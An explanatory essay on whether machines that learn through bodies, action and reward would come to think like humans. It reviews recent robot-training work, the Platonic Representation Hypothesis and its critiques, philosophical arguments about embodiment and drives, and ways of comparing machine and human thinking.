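# Will machines that learn through a body and feedback think like humans?

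## Learning by acting: the background

A system learns by acting when it changes its behavior in response to the results of its own actions. Infants learn to walk this way, and so do some robots. Engineers call such a system an agent, meaning that it senses, acts, and receives the consequences. Some researchers expect the most capable machines to learn this way, through a physical or simulated body, whereas today's chatbots start by learning from text that people wrote. It is an open question whether such machines would think like humans. The answer matters in practice because people predict one another largely by assuming that others think as they do.

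*Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes how Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose control software for robots, trained a robot to plug an Ethernet cable into its socket. The large neural network that already steered the robot could do the rough part of the job but was clumsy over the last millimetre. The robot then practised for two hours, of which only 15 minutes went into attempts and the rest into resets and other overhead. Practice cut the median attempt from 228 time steps to 66. Human operators steering by remote control needed 146, and half of the robot's final attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the company's dataset.

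Someone watching the robot over those two hours would see it go from clumsy to skilled, much like a child learning to tie a shoelace. The observer could safely assume that the child wants the lace tied, noticed which loop slipped, could manage a thicker lace, and would stop if the lace began to tear. Watching the robot doesn't justify any of these assumptions about it. A small network learned to adjust the movements that the large network proposed, and a score determined which adjustments were kept. Whether anything in that process resembles wanting or noticing depends on how the process works.

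### The learning loop

The cable robot learns in a loop. Its cameras provide an observation, o, and a rule turns o into an action, a, such as a slight push to the left. The next observation shows whether the plug slid in or caught on the rim. Then, immediately or after a batch of attempts, a training procedure changes the rule so that actions with good consequences become more likely.

The rule is the policy, written π(a | o): the probability of each action given what the agent senses. In current robots the policy is a neural network. "Good" means a high reward, a number r that the designers attach to outcomes. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give the usual goal, which is to find the policy that maximises

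J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The E stands for the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Reinforcement learning is training that raises this total by trial and error. The word "reward" can mislead, because the reward is used in the training procedure and the agent need not sense it, let alone enjoy it.

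Rewards often arrive late, so the learning procedure has to work out which of several hundred movements led to them. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) shows one solution, on robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function V, learns to estimate from the camera images how much reward is still to come, which here amounts to how close the robot is to finishing. The advantage of an action is the reward collected over the next N steps, plus V at the end of those steps, minus V at the start. When a robot arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had just folded, V fell and the advantage was negative. The team trains the policy on both good and bad movements, each labelled as positive or negative, and then has it produce positive ones.

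An agent can also learn a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action, M(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). The agent can then compare several actions before taking any of them. An agent without a world model reacts directly to its situation in ways it has learned from experience. Dupoux and colleagues liken these direct reactions to habits in animals, and the use of a world model to goal-directed behaviour such as foraging.

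The last term is representation, the pattern of internal activity that a network or a brain uses to encode a thing or a situation. The cable robot's engineers compressed the large network's internal activity into a single summary of the scene. The small network learned from that summary instead of raw pixels, which is a large part of why 15 minutes was enough. It also meant that the robot could learn only the distinctions that the summary preserved.

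Animals learn from the results of their actions throughout their lives, but most AI systems stop doing so once they are deployed. According to Dupoux and colleagues, deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and engineers update them by collecting new data, choosing new rewards and training them again. A toddler directs her own learning, deciding when to watch, when to try something and when to ask.

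### Body, choice and reward

"Embodied", "interactive" and "reinforcement learning" refer to separate features, which real systems combine in almost every way. Writers on this subject often use the terms as if each implied the others.

| Learner | Has a body | Generates its own actions while learning | Learns from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program that plays against itself | no | yes | yes |
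| Robot that moves its arm at random and learns where the hand ends up | yes | yes | no |
| Robot that only copies remote-control recordings | yes | no | no |
| Robot that learns from such recordings once a value function has scored them | yes | no | yes |
| The cable robot during practice | yes | yes | yes |

Here, a body is whatever makes an agent's movements determine what it senses next, and it can be virtual. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that act in the physical world, counts simulated agents that walk through three-dimensional rooms as embodied. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a controller that researchers built with reinforcement learning to adjust the magnets that hold the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It senses a physical process and acts on it, but has nothing one would ordinarily call a body.

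Having a body and learning from reward are separate things, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. When a game-playing program finds a move no grandmaster would consider, that is evidence about choice and reward, not about bodies. Reward also played no part in the graceful movement of a robot that learned by copying human operators.

### Four levels of human-likeness

"Human-like" needs the same treatment, and a Reuters report in Arab News contains a good test case. Zhu Mingxuan, who leads robot AI development at the Chinese company JoyIn Technology, described a robot that repeatedly failed to put headphones into a cupboard beyond its reach. After engineers showed it videos of people doing the task, the robot pushed a box towards the cupboard and tried to step onto it.

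This looks strikingly human at the level of behaviour, meaning what a system does and which errors it makes. The resemblance is partial at a second level, the course of learning, which covers the order in which abilities appear and how much and what kind of experience they require. Toddlers also learn from watching others, but they have already spent a year or more climbing on furniture. A third level is representations. The network may encode the box as something to stand on, similar to stools and stairs, or it may encode a sequence of images that tends to precede success. The anecdote doesn't show which. It also gives no evidence about the fourth level, motives, meaning what the system pursues and would go on pursuing if circumstances changed.

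A machine can resemble humans at one level without resembling them at another. Six-month-old infants tell monkey faces apart about as readily as human ones, but by nine months, as Dupoux and colleagues recount, they have specialised in human faces and lost much of the other ability. A network that learns from labelled photographs could match an adult's accuracy without ever going through that narrowing. Similarly, children roll and crawl before they stand, and they do not begin by imitating how adults walk, but an engineer can train a simulated biped to walk without it ever crawling. Even people can share representations and differ in their motives. A burglar and a householder, for example, may have the same mental map of a house but opposite aims.

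So a claim that a machine "thinks like a human" is incomplete until it specifies a level. Success at one level may be evidence about another, but the link between them needs an argument.

### From the child machine to Cog

The idea of raising a machine like a child is as old as artificial intelligence research. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that a program imitating an adult mind would be too hard to write, and proposed writing one that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. He included rewards and punishments but thought they could be only part of that education. He did not think a body was essential, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate somehow.

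For several decades most researchers instead wrote programs that manipulated symbols. Their robots sensed the world, constructed an internal description of it, reasoned over the description and then acted. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, recall that this approach suited chess but worked badly in real rooms, where the description repeatedly stopped matching the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised the whole approach. His robots had layers of simple links from sensors to motors and no central description; it was better, he wrote, "to use the world as its own model". They were robust and quick, but their abilities were only insect-like. *Physical AI* points out that such results count against the need for a complete world model, but do not show that an agent can plan far ahead or reason about absent things without internal state.

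In 1993 Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein set out plans at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, trunk and arms. Their hypothesis was that human-level intelligence requires long experience of dealing with people, of the kind infants get. It had two parts. One was that human thought depends on the structure of the human body, so a similar body should make similar thoughts more likely. The other was that people would treat a human-shaped machine more like a child and so teach it as they would a child. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, objected that the team should have built Cog in software, because robotics was really a software problem. Work on Cog had ended by 2003, and the robot had not come near human-level intelligence. Because it had received so little of the experience a child gets, the project did little to confirm or refute the hypothesis.

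Developmental robotics, which took shape around the same time, pursued the same ambition through smaller experiments. Its researchers borrow single mechanisms from infancy and test them on machines. Some freeze most of a robot's joints and release them gradually, so that it has fewer movements to explore at first. Others compare ways of babbling. A robot learns more from each attempt if it picks a place to reach for and works backwards to the motor command than if it tries random commands, because random commands produce many redundant movements. The approach has produced many demonstrations, but nobody has yet raised a robot through anything like a whole childhood. In the studies that *Physical AI* reviews, researchers mostly test each mechanism alone and over a short period.

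### How companies train robots in 2025 and 2026

A few researchers are pursuing machines that learn without human data, but nearly every leading commercial robot model begins with recordings of people.

*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes teleoperation, a long-established method in which a person moves a robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the robot's joint positions. A neural network is trained to predict the person's next action from one moment of the log. The data fit the robot exactly because they come from it, but they are expensive to collect, since each hour ties up a machine and an operator. Operators also often work without any sense of touch. One large academic effort took 50 collectors at 13 institutions a year to gather 76,000 recordings. The roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated in 2025 that the largest such datasets held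 about one year of robot experience, while a person would need some 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a vision-language model. Companies have since built larger robot datasets. Robbyant, the robotics unit of China's Ant Group, told Reuters that it had used 50,000 hours of human-guided robot movement, which is nearly six years of continuous motion but still far short of 100,000.

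Companies have therefore looked for ways to record people without a robot in the room. Xiaomi gave people handheld grippers fitted with cameras. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports that this yielded about 100,000 hours of recordings from more than 1,700 settings, and that success in unfamiliar environments rose from about 25 to 75 percent as the team used more of the data. A second stage added over 7,200 hours from robots in real homes, according to ETV Bharat's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

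Generalist, an American company, collects data from wearable devices on people as they work. It had 270,000 hours of this data when it published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* in November 2025, and over half a million when it published *GEN-1* the following April. GEN-1's base model was trained without any robot data. After training on about one hour of robot data for each task, GEN-1 averaged 99 percent success on jobs such as folding boxes and servicing robot vacuum cleaners, while networks trained from scratch averaged 19 percent.

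First-person video is even cheaper. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of it, roughly 170 years of waking life, before using any video from a robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) used 50,000 hours, with people's movements aligned to the images, and then added robot demonstrations. *PRIME W0* (2026) used 10,000 hours of robot demonstration data, of which 60 percent came from teleoperation, 30 percent from handheld recordings and 10 percent from simulation.

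Training data is easiest to produce at scale in simulation. One team produced 780,000 simulated trajectories, equivalent to about 6,500 hours of demonstration, in 11 hours. But the simulator's model of physics may be wrong about friction or contact. A common remedy is to vary the simulated physics at random so that the policy cannot depend on any one version. In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, while a conventional program chose which turns to make. OpenAI widened the variation whenever the policy worked across the current range. In ten trials at each difficulty, the real hand solved cubes that needed 15 turns six times and the hardest cubes, which needed 26, twice.

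Reinforcement learning on physical robots is usually the last stage of training. According to Physical Intelligence, demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time, but rarely every time. Amin and colleagues began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robots attempt each task while people stepped in to correct mistakes, and retrained them between rounds. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. Robots can learn from reward with much less human help when they can check their own success. After more than 580,000 attempts, robots in an earlier study learned to grasp unfamiliar objects 96 percent of the time. Grasping suits this method because a robot can tell whether its hand is empty, but success is harder to check in most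 household tasks.

### Is embodied AI really embodied?

Companies and laboratories call most of this work "embodied AI", but Hoffmann and Patni think the name is too generous. In the systems they reviewed, from 2022 to 2024, the intelligence is in a large model and the body is a peripheral. Three to ten times a second, a typical model outputs seven numbers that set the gripper's position, angle and opening. These numbers leave out the joints and forces, so the controller has little chance to exploit the robot's body.

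Hoffmann and Patni's deeper complaint is about how these robots learn, and it rests on an experiment published by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein in 1963. Held and Hein reared kittens in darkness and let them see only inside an apparatus in which one kitten walked about and its movements drove a trolley carrying another, so both received similar visual stimulation. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked could guide their paws by sight, avoid an apparent drop and blink at an approaching object. Hoffmann and Patni argue that a robot that learns from teleoperation is like the kitten in the trolley. It has one advantage, because its recordings can include motor commands as well as images, but it never tries an action and sees what follows. They recommend active learning in a single body, through reinforcement learning, as a more embodied approach.

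The cable robot and the robots that make espresso do choose their own actions and learn from the results, as the paper demanded, but this practice is only a small part of their learning. The cable robot's small network receives the large network's proposed movement as an input, and training keeps it close to that proposal unless an alternative seems likely to work better. *PRIME W0* still translates all its data into positions and angles of the gripper. Training on bare video of people moves even further from what the paper called for, since video, unlike a teleoperation log, contains no motor commands. In this respect, DYNA-2 in its first stage of training is closer to the passive kitten than the older robots were.

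The objection has held up less well as a prediction of competence. Hoffmann and Patni expected learning without self-chosen action to be "inefficient", and the passive kittens failed outright. But GEN-1 learned from half a million hours of other bodies' movements and needed about an hour of data from its own body to become reliable at several tasks. Some of its speed came from learning by experience, so it doesn't test passive data alone, but such data has plainly helped robots more than the kitten results would suggest.

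The objection is largely right about where the skill comes from, and that source is what matters for human-likeness. The robots of 2026 are mainly evidence about systems that learn from recorded human movement and then practise a little. They are much weaker evidence about what a mind would be like if acting had formed it from the start.

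## Reasons to expect a human-like mind, and reasons not to

Nobody has yet built a highly capable mind that learned only by acting, so predictions about such a mind rest mostly on argument. People who expect it to resemble ours emphasise mainly that it would share our physical world, and perhaps our way of learning. Doubters emphasise that it would lack a human body, human drives and, in some designs, human teachers. The two sides often fail to address each other's arguments, because one is discussing how the mind would represent the world and the other is discussing its motives.

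### One world, one set of concepts?

The same chair can hold up a person, a dog or a robot. If all capable learners have to capture such facts, they may end up with similar concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) applies this old idea to neural networks. The hypothesis is that networks trained on images and networks trained on text will converge on the same statistical model of the world. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, with images and sentences as the shadows. Work on the hypothesis began in early 2023, when researchers could see that larger networks with more training data did better at many tasks, but not why (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

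Huh and colleagues expect convergence for three reasons. Each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so a network that does many tasks has fewer options left. A large network is more likely than a small one to be able to use the best option. Training also favours simple solutions, which makes a large network less likely to reach the right answers in an unusual way.

Testing the idea requires a measure of representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar or different inside. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network encoded most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language network encoded most similarly. The score is the average share of items that appear on both lists:

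s = average over i of |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / 10

Here V(i) and L(i) are the two lists for item i. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the scores only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is weak agreement or strong agreement blurred by noise.

They also offer a derivation. Suppose that each sense is a one-to-one recoding of events in the world, so that nothing gets lost or added. A common training method has a network judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The ideal network for this task encodes observations so that the similarity of any two, up to a constant, is

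K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than chance would predict. One-to-one recoding leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a network trained on images and a network trained on text would arrive at the same similarities. Huh and colleagues found some support for this in colour. They compared which colours tend to occur together in photographs with what language models had learned from text, and both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

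A learner's actions change what it encounters and how often, so a machine that learns by acting would learn different relationships between things than people do, even in the same physical world. A cleaning robot, for example, encounters chair legs together with dust and cables, while people encounter chairs together with tables and guests. Senses also differ in what they convey. Huh and colleagues point out that touch conveys shape but not colour, and suggest that the information two senses share limits how closely the representations learned from them can agree. They also grant that narrow, special-purpose systems might not converge, that robotics shows less convergence so far, and that some of the resemblance to human thinking may come from researchers setting out to imitate it.

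Later work has weakened the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can look alike by chance. On several popular measures, two unrelated networks score as more similar when they encode things in more dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deep networks higher scores because they have more pairs of layers to try. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled pairs produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The networks still matched in which items they placed near each other, but not in how close together they placed them.

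Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then found that this surviving agreement is coarse. In a pool of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be whatever other vehicles are there. In a pool of 15 million, a vision network can find cars in the same pose, while a language network can find captions about the same model of car. Agreement between one such pair of networks fell from 0.135 in the small pool to 0.008 in the large one. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large pools, so the measure itself didn't cause the drop. More detailed captions raised agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. They compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the perceptual world that each kind of animal inhabits, such as a tick's world of heat gradients or a bat's world of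 echoes.

So the evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. A capable machine may well sort the world into dogs, chairs and cars as we do, yet differ from us on which dogs are alike. Even the shared categories may not come from the world alone, because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. Both kinds of network therefore learned from human decisions about what to photograph and what to mention.

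*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closest to testing agents that act. It examines networks that predict how a scene will change, and reports evidence of convergence, within limits that depend on the networks' architecture. But the networks model the same environment, and they make predictions from the features of a vision network already trained on photographs. The study therefore can't show what would happen to learners that had to build their own perception in different bodies. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that alignment scores may partly reflect spurious correlations. It recommends examining how a system uses a representation in a task.

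*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* sensibly divides the question by type of concept. It predicts that once a machine has learned a concept such as "dog" or "round", further progress won't make that concept strange, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are less stable. Physicists have replaced most of theirs since ancient Greece, and a machine that outdid physicists would probably replace today's. People invent other concepts for a purpose, such as the pawn in chess. Nobody would think of a pawn without wanting to play, so a machine with other purposes might never form these concepts and might form many that we lack.

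### Would a different body mean different concepts?

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the best-known argument that a different body would lead to a different mind, in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) and *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999). They trace basic concepts such as up and down, front and back, and inside and outside to life in an upright body under gravity. People then use these concepts as metaphors for abstract ones, as when they say that prices rise, the future lies ahead, or a student grasps an idea. On this view, a creature with a different body would have different basic concepts and, through them, different abstract ones. Lakoff and Johnson ask what "up" could mean to a spherical being that lived outside any gravitational field.

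The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro named this view, that an organism's body limits the concepts it can acquire, the conceptualization hypothesis in *Embodied Cognition* (2011). He was not convinced by it. Metaphors show that people talk about abstract matters in bodily terms, but not that they could only have learned the concepts that way. The spherical being is also a poor guide to robots, because both its shape and its surroundings differ from ours. A wheeled robot in a kitchen never stands up, but it can still learn from gravity and falling cups.

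Shapiro's own case, in *The Mind Incarnate* (2004), rests on perception. Its target is the idea that mind and body are separable, so that a human mind could run in a very different body much as a program runs on different computers. Hearing shows what is wrong with this. People locate a sound partly by the delay between its arrival at one ear and at the other. For a distant source at an angle θ from straight ahead, the delay is roughly

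t = d sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the ears and c is the speed of sound. With ears 20 centimetres apart, a delay of 0.3 milliseconds means that the source is about 30 degrees to one side. With ears 40 centimetres apart, the same delay means 15 degrees. A procedure that works in a human head would therefore give wrong answers in a wider one. The body supplies part of the calculation, and a mind that relies on one body can't move unchanged into another.

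Andy Clark is a leading advocate of embodied approaches to the mind, but in "Pressing the Flesh" (2008) he denied that different bodies must mean different minds. Clark argued that a body matters because of its role in the whole system, and that a change elsewhere in the system can make up for a change in the body. In the hearing example, the only adjustment needed for the wider head is a new value of d. Children's brains make this adjustment as their heads grow.

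Clark's reply establishes that a machine with an unfamiliar body could think like a human. It might not, because something has to make the compensating changes, and training rewards only what works in the body the machine has. A robot with a two-fingered gripper, for example, has little use for the difference between pinching an egg and cradling it. Shapiro's argument also has limits, because the width of a head is far removed from abstract concepts such as justice. Differences in bodies seem most likely to matter for concepts of space, touch and handling, and less likely to matter the further a concept is from these.

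The colour result complicates the arguments on both sides. A language model without eyes recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours from text. But the people who wrote that text could see, so their bodies may have shaped the model indirectly.

### Learning machinery and drives

Jacob Cannell expects more resemblance than Huh and colleagues do. He has argued since 2015 that brains and deep networks are essentially the same kind of system. He argues that physics allows only a narrow range of efficient solutions, and that brains and networks both approximate ideal statistical inference. Language models also train on text that human brains produced. Cannell concludes that brains and networks form much the same internal representations, and that there is nothing alien about language models.

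One critic replied with the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Given the same kind of data as a person, AIXI would do the inference perfectly, yet it would predict its neighbours by simulating them in full detail, which is nothing like how people understand each other. Similar data and similar principles are therefore not enough to produce a human-like mind, and limits on computing must also play a part. Cannell recognises this in appealing to efficiency, but brains and machines face different limits, since a brain runs on about 20 watts and a data centre runs on millions.

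Cannell's remaining argument, which rests on training with human text, is strong. A network that learns to reproduce what people write will probably pick up some of how they think. But this argument doesn't apply to a machine that learns without human data, so we can't use it to predict what acting and reward alone would produce.

Cannell also doesn't think that shared representations guarantee shared goals. He notes that two AIXI agents with identical models of the world could still end up killing each other because their rewards differed. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes this distinction between world models and rewards central to his account. In it, evolution is an outer loop that selected the brain's learning rules and its innate drives, which act as a reward function. A single life is an inner loop, in which the brain uses those rules to learn about the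 world and acquires goals under the influence of those drives. Engineers could copy the learning rules, but they would still have to write the reward function, and it need not be a human one.

Byrnes and Cannell argued over this at length online. Cannell thought that evolution supplied only a few simple drives, and that what people usually call values, such as wanting to save the world or do God's work, are concepts learned from culture. He thought the most important drives were curiosity and "empowerment", a drive to have influence. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information I(A; S′) between an agent's actions A and the later state of the world S′. It is high when different actions reliably lead to different results. On this view, children want status because it brings influence over other people, so they need no separate drive for it. Cannell argued that any capable learner would need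 something like empowerment, since the real world rarely provides a score, and that if such a learner grew up on human culture, its values would mostly fall within the human range.

Byrnes gave revenge as a counterexample. People crave revenge for its own sake, not because they have worked out that it is useful, and they sometimes pursue it even if it means sacrificing everything else they want. This makes sense if the drive evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Social drives also vary greatly between typical people, autistic people and sociopaths, and all three groups include highly competent people, so competence doesn't depend on having the typical drives. Byrnes then imagined a developer who rewards a machine for satisfying its curiosity and for every increase in the developer's bank balance. The machine would have a drive that no human has ever had, and it might still become very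 capable.

They also disagreed about whether curiosity alone would make a learner attend to people. Byrnes thought that an agent with nothing but curiosity might study the colours of pebbles forever, and that humans need an inborn attraction to faces and voices to stay interested in people. Cannell replied that infants hear speech from birth, and any good learner will model it simply because there is so much of it.

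Cannell and Byrnes ended up closer than they had first seemed. Cannell accepted that empathy has an innate basis, that a competent agent could lack it, and that designers would have to put it in. He added that it is probably more fragile than the general learning system. Byrnes accepted that a handful of innate reactions might explain most of human social life. Their agreement about empathy matters more than their dispute over the number of drives, because it exposes a gap in the argument from culture. A machine can learn what people value without valuing it. Byrnes's example is the high-functioning sociopath who understands honour very well but is not moved by it.

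In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that values converge for the same reason concepts do. He thinks that few kinds of mind work well and that values are made out of concepts, so the pressure to be competent should shape both. If octopuses had invented modern AI, for example, they would first have needed chip factories, worldwide supply chains and a way of setting prices, all of which require cooperation on an enormous scale. Viteri considers learning to cooperate with ever larger groups very similar to moral progress, so he expects that these octopuses would have reasonably human values by then.

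Viteri admits that the link between cooperation and human values still needs an argument, since a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also coordinate very well. He also expects machines to become powerful before they become wise. The octopuses in the example had to build their own economy, but a machine in a laboratory can run on chips and electricity from ours, so it can be competent without facing the pressure the example relies on.

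Viteri's essay opens with a machine that has something like a human childhood, perhaps with a loving family and playmates. Byrnes replied that this environment alone can't make a mind human-like. A rock in a loving family does nothing. A chess program that wanders round the house until it finds a board, then plays against itself for ten years, will learn about chess. Children play with other children because they want to, and they say they are hungry when they are, but a network that learned only to predict what it hears would say "I'm hungry" when other people tend to say it.

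Viteri answered that the designer need only shape the training process lightly, for example by having several language models exchange messages while they train on internet text. Byrnes objected that no child learns from the internet, and that such models would sound human because they had imitated humans. He is right, because a human-like result from models trained on internet text would be evidence for the power of imitation, and we could learn little from it about upbringing.

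### Learning past human thought

David Silver and Richard Sutton expect the strongest AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience, and probably to find better ways of thinking than human language. They don't regard human-likeness as something to preserve. Silver led Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argue that AI is running out of high-quality human data, and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people already know. Agents that act can produce endless new data. If their rewards come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, they can also discover good ideas that a human judge would have rated poorly.

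Silver and Sutton argue that a machine trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, while one trained to reason like people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want machines to be able to do the same.

Both have since founded companies on this idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. By April, it had raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Its system doesn't exist yet, but its investors hope for a "superlearner" that will discover everything for itself. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say that it will begin with elementary motor skills and have no pre-training.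 Index Ventures, in *The Superlearner*, hopes it will rediscover language, science and mathematics.

Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton argues that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own outputs, and so can't make real discoveries. This objection is stronger against systems that only imitate than against current language models, where it is weak because companies also train them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

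*The Oak Architecture*, Sutton's outline of Oak Lab's planned design, describes an agent that never stops learning and makes its own abstractions. The agent picks out a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns how, learns to predict the consequences, and uses those predictions to plan. A person might come to treat "door open" as a useful abstraction in this way. An agent with different sensors and experiences would build its abstractions from different features, and nothing in the process would make them more like ours.

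In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed also explain their view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to rely on approximations and keep revising them. They call this the big world hypothesis. If it is true, it counts against convergence. Huh and colleagues expect large networks to converge on the best representation because they are large enough to reach it. But an agent that is always too small for its world has to choose what to leave out, and that choice will depend on where it has been and what it is trying to do.

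Still, learning without human data removes only one reason a machine might think like us. A superlearner in a physical body would have to deal with gravity, solid objects and perhaps people, and might reinvent many of our concepts for handling them. It may also be much harder to build than the successes in games suggest. Chess and Go have exact rules, and a program can play millions of practice games quickly. A robot practices more slowly, partly because someone has to clean up when it drops a cup.

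Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubts that animals learn from scratch. In "Animals vs Ghosts" (2025), he points out that a zebra can run soon after it is born, which it could not do if it had to learn everything by trial and error. It inherits most of that ability through evolution. Language models instead start by training on human documents, and Karpathy calls them ghosts, bodiless and imperfect copies of what people have written. He suggests that they may come to differ from animals as aeroplanes differ from birds.

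The contrast between animals and ghosts is useful because it shows how little a superlearner would have in common with either. It would have neither an animal's inheritance from evolution nor a ghost's inheritance from human writing. But the contrast is already too simple to divide all machines into two kinds, because the robots of 2026 learn from records of human movement and then practise in bodies of their own.

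### What an experiment could check

Most existing systems learned from human data, so their resemblance to people is consistent with nearly all of these arguments. A better test would change one factor and hold the others fixed. Researchers can also check whether larger and better networks match brain activity more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that they should if networks approach a true model of reality as they grow and improve, and brains have such a model too. But language models could also match brains more closely because they get better at imitating human text. The same trend in agents that never learned from human data would be much stronger evidence.

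| Argument | Experiment | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| One world, one set of concepts (Huh and colleagues) | Train agents with different senses and no human data on more and more tasks | Their representations grow more alike, and more like those in brains |
| Drift in theoretical concepts (*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*) | Compare concepts of everyday objects with concepts of physics as a system improves | Everyday concepts stay recognisable while theoretical ones move away from ours |
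| Shared learning principles (Cannell) | Give a network the sights and sounds that a child receives | It forms similar representations and makes similar mistakes |
| Bodies shape concepts (Lakoff and Johnson) | Train identical networks in different bodies in the same rooms | They group the same objects differently |
| Different bodies, same mind (Clark) | Repeat this, but adjust each network to make up for its body | The differences shrink or disappear |
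| Drives set motives (Byrnes) | Give identical learners the same surroundings and different rewards | They learn similar facts but pursue different goals |
| Competence shapes values (Viteri) | Run the same experiment with learners that must cooperate in ever larger groups | Their goals grow more alike despite the different rewards |
| Experience leads past human thought (Silver and Sutton) | Train matched agents with and without human data | The agents without it eventually do better, by less human methods |
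| Animals start with an inheritance (Karpathy) | Compare a learner that starts from nothing with a newborn animal | The learner needs far more experience to reach the same skill |

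## How machine and human thinking are compared

Most of those experiments end in a comparison, such as whether two agents' representations have become more similar. Researchers can measure similarity in several ways, but each method covers only one level. Error consistency compares behaviour, the earth mover's distance can compare the course of learning, and a larger group of methods compares representations, but there is no standard measure for comparing motives.

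Neuroscientists often use a different set of levels, proposed by David Marr: the problem a brain solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) doubt that research on any one of these levels will be enough to make AI safe, because it is hard to forecast which properties of the brain matter. The measures in this section leave out the physical machinery, so even a perfect score would show at most that a machine runs the same algorithm as a person on different hardware.

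### Making the same mistakes

Accuracy says little about how a system thinks, because two systems can get the same number of answers right and fail on different questions. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a finer measure, error consistency, to compare people with image-recognition networks. Both see the same pictures, and the researcher marks each answer right or wrong. The two agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Since two accurate systems will often agree by chance, the score subtracts chance agreement:

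κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that systems A and B each name 80 of 100 pictures correctly, as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 68 | 12 |
| A wrong | 12 | 8 |

If two systems are each right on 80 of 100 pictures, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. In this example, they agree on 76 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so chance agreement is 68 percent. Agreement beyond chance is measured by κ, which here is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. Most of the 76 percent agreement arises only because both systems are good at the task. A κ of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 that their errors were unrelated.

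In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret κ, for systems of equal accuracy, as the share of answers that one system would have to copy from the other if it gave the rest independently. In the example, if B copied a quarter of its answers from A, the two would agree on 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.68 = 76 percent of pictures.

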